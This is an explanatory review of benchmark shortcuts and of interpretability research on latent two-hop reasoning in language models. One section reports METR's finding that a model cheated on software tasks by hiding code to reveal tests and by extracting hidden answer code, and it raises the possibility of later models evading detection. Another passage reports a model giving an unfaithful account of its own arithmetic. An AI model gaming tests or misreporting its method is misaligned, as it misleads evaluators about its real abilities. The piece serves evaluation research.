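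The models overused the new option less when they could see the question. DeepSeek-R1 70B rarely picked it when a right answer was available, but picked it in only 58% of the cases where there was no right answer. In the rest it chose a wrong option, which suggests that models sometimes choose whatever looks best without checking that it is right.

Raman and colleagues advise researchers to have a model reason from the question alone, then show it the options and ask for a single letter. Most reasoning models cannot follow this procedure because they start reasoning again when they see the options. Making the wrong options harder is not enough either, since reasoning models gained more from seeing MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from seeing MMLU's.

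### Auditing the items

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the distinction between strategies to check benchmarks. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answer each item without seeing its question and guess what the question was. The tool takes a majority vote and flags a shortcut only if the models chose the right option but guessed a question that doesn't match the real one.

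On TruthfulQA, for example, models chose the correct answer from the options alone 83% of the time, but the tool flagged only 6% of the items. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues conclude that option-only accuracy overstates the problem.

The 6% may be too low. Raman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a decision tree, a very simple type of program, got almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. A decision tree doesn't reconstruct questions, so the options must contain strong cues. The options may also make the question easy to guess. If one says that swallowed seeds pass through the body and another says that they grow in the stomach, almost anyone could work out the question, even someone who had used a cue to choose an answer. The tool would not flag that item. It also wrongly counts it as a shortcut when a model uses relevant knowledge to reject three false options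 without guessing the question.

GPT-5's verdicts on shortcuts agreed with human annotation on 82% of 271 items. However, the annotators judged whether the two questions meant the same thing, not how the model made its choice.

The tool also searches for items online and checks them against 19 rules for writing exam questions. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA items on the web. This is a problem for answer matching too, because a model can recall a published answer without seeing any options. Of the three types of flaw, writing errors affected the comparison of models most. Removing items with shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged, while removing those with at least two writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth.

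Earlier repairs had introduced new errors. The share of items in which an option marked wrong was correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. In one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the recorded answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. GoldenSwag had fewer items with several right answers than HellaSwag, but more with options that didn't fit the question's grammar.

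BenchMarker flags such items but does not fix them. When three language models were given the errors it detected in TruthfulQA and asked to correct the items, about two thirds of the rewritten items still broke at least two rules, and more than half had a new error.

### When the score depends on how the model succeeded

Models can also take shortcuts on tests that aren't multiple choice. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, gives them software tasks. It reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. These tasks have no options to compare, but the files and programs around them can reveal the answer.

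In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

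Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three as intended, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if researchers discard the attempts where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also varied with how cheating was counted, but by much more.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
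|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far longer than its tasks can reliably measure.

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill. Choosing between 11.3 and 270 hours therefore partly means deciding what the benchmark should measure, much like deciding whether reconstructing a missing question should count as knowing science.

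A model has to run commands to extract hidden source code, which gives METR a record to examine, whereas a model that picks the car engine because it doesn't belong in a kitchen may leave only the letter of its answer. But METR can count only the cheating it detects, and it adds that the wording of its prompts and tasks may affect how often models cheat. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, it used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

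## 2024–2026: looking inside the network for the unstated step

A model that answers with a single letter leaves no written steps to check, and any steps it does write may not reflect how it reached the answer. In either case, researchers can look for the missing step in the network's internal computation. If a model answers the question about rubbing sticks together by recalling that friction produces heat, something in its internal activity should represent friction, although the question never uses the word. A researcher who found that activity could alter it and see whether the answer changed, just as one can delete a sentence from a passage to test whether the answer depends on it.

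Most of this work uses two-hop questions about well-known facts, because the unstated step is then a single name, the bridge entity. The model has to answer immediately, without writing that name down. If it still uses the bridge entity to reach the answer, researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. It may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that one name suggests the other.

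Single neurons don't settle this, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a replacement model, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. It imitates part of the original network with 30 million "features", few of which are active at any one time. The analysis has four steps:

1. The researchers run the prompt and record which features are active.
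2. They read other texts that activate each feature and give it a label. Several features responded to a variety of subjects connected with Texas but not to Dallas or Austin in particular, so the researchers grouped them by hand as "Texas".
3. They draw a graph of how strongly the features influence one another and the answer, and remove the parts that contribute little.
4. They strengthen or suppress groups of features in the original model, to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

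In the graph, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the probability of "Austin". But the Dallas features also linked directly to features that promote "Austin", without going through the Texas features.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened too, and the most likely answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Next they left "Dallas" in the prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, taken from a similar prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports five of these swaps.

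| Features that replaced Texas | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

A remembered association between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Constantinople". The model must have some way of getting from a place to its capital, and the Texas features feed into it. The intervention had to be much stronger for the three places that aren't US states, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a computation about states.

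The importance of the direct link is harder to judge. If it had determined the answer, the model should have kept saying "Austin" after the swap, since "Dallas" was still in the prompt. However, the researchers set the Texas features to a negative value rather than zero, which may have suppressed "Austin" enough to hide the link's effect. None of their interventions isolates the link. They conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist in this example. Unlike HotpotQA's weak distractors, an association between Dallas and Austin comes from the training text, so it can't be detected by examining the question.

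### 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the model's internal method with its own account of it. When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, ending with a feature for results near 92. Another group handled only the last digits, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

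The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also analysed how the model produced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

This explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it isn't faithful, although the model did combine the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. Unlike a chain of thought, the explanation came after the answer.

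A test with a journal reference supported the label on the last-digit feature. The feature is also active when the model predicts the year for volume 36 of *Polymer*, which can be found by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### How common the two steps are

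Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in a particular case. A year earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) had looked for both steps in three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

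To detect the first step, they took the list of numbers that represents the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" at some layer of the network. They then treated it as if it came from the last layer, where the model converts such numbers into a probability for every token:

$$\text{recall}_\ell = \log\,\text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x_\ell)\,W_U\right)_b$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it, $W_U$ is the conversion matrix, and $b$ is the first token of "Stevie Wonder". The score should rise when the prompt refers to Stevie Wonder. Yang and colleagues compared this score with the score for a prompt about the singer of "Thriller" or a plagiarist of "Superstition". To test the second step, they changed $x_\ell$ to raise the score and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder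 is".

| Evidence | Share of cases | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First step | about 70% | 50% |
| Second step | about 60% | 50% |
| Both | about 40% | 25% |

Two unrelated events with probabilities of 70% and 60% would occur together 42% of the time, so the last row doesn't show that one step makes the other more likely. The results also varied widely by prompt type. For up to 23% of the types, both steps appeared in more than 80% of cases. The first step was more common in larger models, but the second was not.

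These tests record the direction of a change, however small, and they don't show that the two-step route decided the answer. The recall score would be the same for Stevie Wonder as for anyone else whose name begins with the same token. But the score is measured at one layer and one position in the prompt, and Yang and colleagues expect the real computation to be more spread out, so they may have underestimated how often the two-step route occurs.

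### Removing remembered pairs

A right answer to a two-hop question may still come from a remembered pair of names. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should recall 1984 and then the United States. But she is American, and her name appears alongside "United States" in many documents. The same researchers tried to exclude such questions in a second study, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. They built a dataset called SOCRATES and scored models on it as follows:

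1. They paired facts that are probably well known separately but seldom appear together, and used templates to turn them into about 100,000 test cases.
2. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every case in which the first entity and the answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 cases.
3. For each model, they dropped questions it could answer with the name removed, as in "the year the person was born". This is a partial-input test applied to single questions.
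4. They dropped answers in which the model wrote out the intermediate fact or listed several candidates.
5. Among the remaining questions, they took those where the model knew both single facts, and calculated how often it also got the two-hop question right.

They tested 41 models, and the two best had similar results.

| Two-hop questions right, given both facts (%) | All | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
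|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 82.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 84.5 | 5.7 |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. A typical year question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 cases and a country in only 166, so the overall score mostly reflects the year questions, and the country scores come from a small sample.

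Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about a country together. In Mistral 7B, a smaller model, the researchers could read the bridge entity from the model's internal activity more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%. So when a question depends on a year, the model probably needs to write the year down to reach the answer. But a model that can find an anthem without writing down the country may not need the country's name even when it does write it.

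On a comparison dataset with the same mix of question types but no filtering, scores were about three times as high. Shortcuts are the obvious reason, though the filter may also have left more obscure people and universities, whose facts could be harder to combine. The filter is approximate because the developers of most of these models keep their training data private, but OLMo 7B's data is public. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo had learned both facts at some point in training and probably wasn't guessing. It combined the facts in 13 of them, and in 12 of those it had learned the single facts first. None of its training sequences contained both the first entity and the answer, so a small model can occasionally take both steps without having seen the two together.

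Models can also fail when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and says which of them shares a birth year with each of three other people. When asked for the birth year of one of the other three, most of the models did no better than guessing (33.3%). Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

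### Swapping the spider for an ant

Later studies examined where the process fails when a model knows both facts. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that a model often retrieves the bridge entity but does not use it in its later layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the usual assumption that the steps occur in order from layer to layer. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports more success with Google's Gemma-2-27B on puzzles that give pairs of names without saying how they are related. With 20 examples, the model was highly accurate and seemed to represent the bridge entity first.

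The most direct tests on recent models are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Its method, the Jacobian lens, also translates internal activity into words, but first corrects for the way representations change between layers:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x_\ell)\right)$$

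The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over a thousand prompts. If $J_\ell$ left the activity unchanged, the lens would be the same conversion that Yang and colleagues' recall score uses. The lens outputs a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

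For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-hop prompts, such a swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures measure how often changing the bridge redirects the answer, so they can't be compared with scores on SOCRATES, which count correct answers to filtered questions.

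The swap would prove little if the component for "spider" already contained some of the answer, "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the models apparently used the bridge before computing the answer. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the steps also appeared in order, with 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the list at successively later layers.

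Finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model is using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout for both tasks, so the readout alone could not show that the model was using the concept in only one of them.

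### From one prompt to a benchmark

The Jacobian lens can find only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly unreadable for the first third of the layers. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that a model skipped the intermediate step. In a related experiment on single-step prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France, swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the models process small numbers differently, or the lens represents numbers badly. *J-Space*, an introduction to the method on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but the 50-prompt results come from Anthropic's own models.

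Attribution graphs cover more kinds of concept but take far more work. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those examples, the graph captures only a small part of the computation. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly and leaves out how the network decides which earlier words to attend to. The researchers chose their labels before testing them, which guards against fitting the labels to the results, but grouping features under a name like "Texas" still simplifies what each one does.

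*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs two hours to analyse one prompt. At that rate, analysing HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions would take about ten years of full-time work. If only a quarter of the questions gave readable graphs, that quarter would probably not be typical of the rest, so nobody could use it to estimate how often the model takes a shortcut on the whole benchmark.

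The missing step in a two-hop question is also unusually simple. For the question about the sticks, a researcher could look for "friction", swap it for "gravity" and see whether the model still chose the sticks. But the written explanation consists of five statements, whereas these methods find concepts. Even in the Dallas example, the researchers didn't find the statement that Dallas is in Texas; they inferred it from the way one group of features activated another. The statement that a stick is an object may have no counterpart in the model, because a model could connect rubbing sticks with friction without first classifying sticks as objects.
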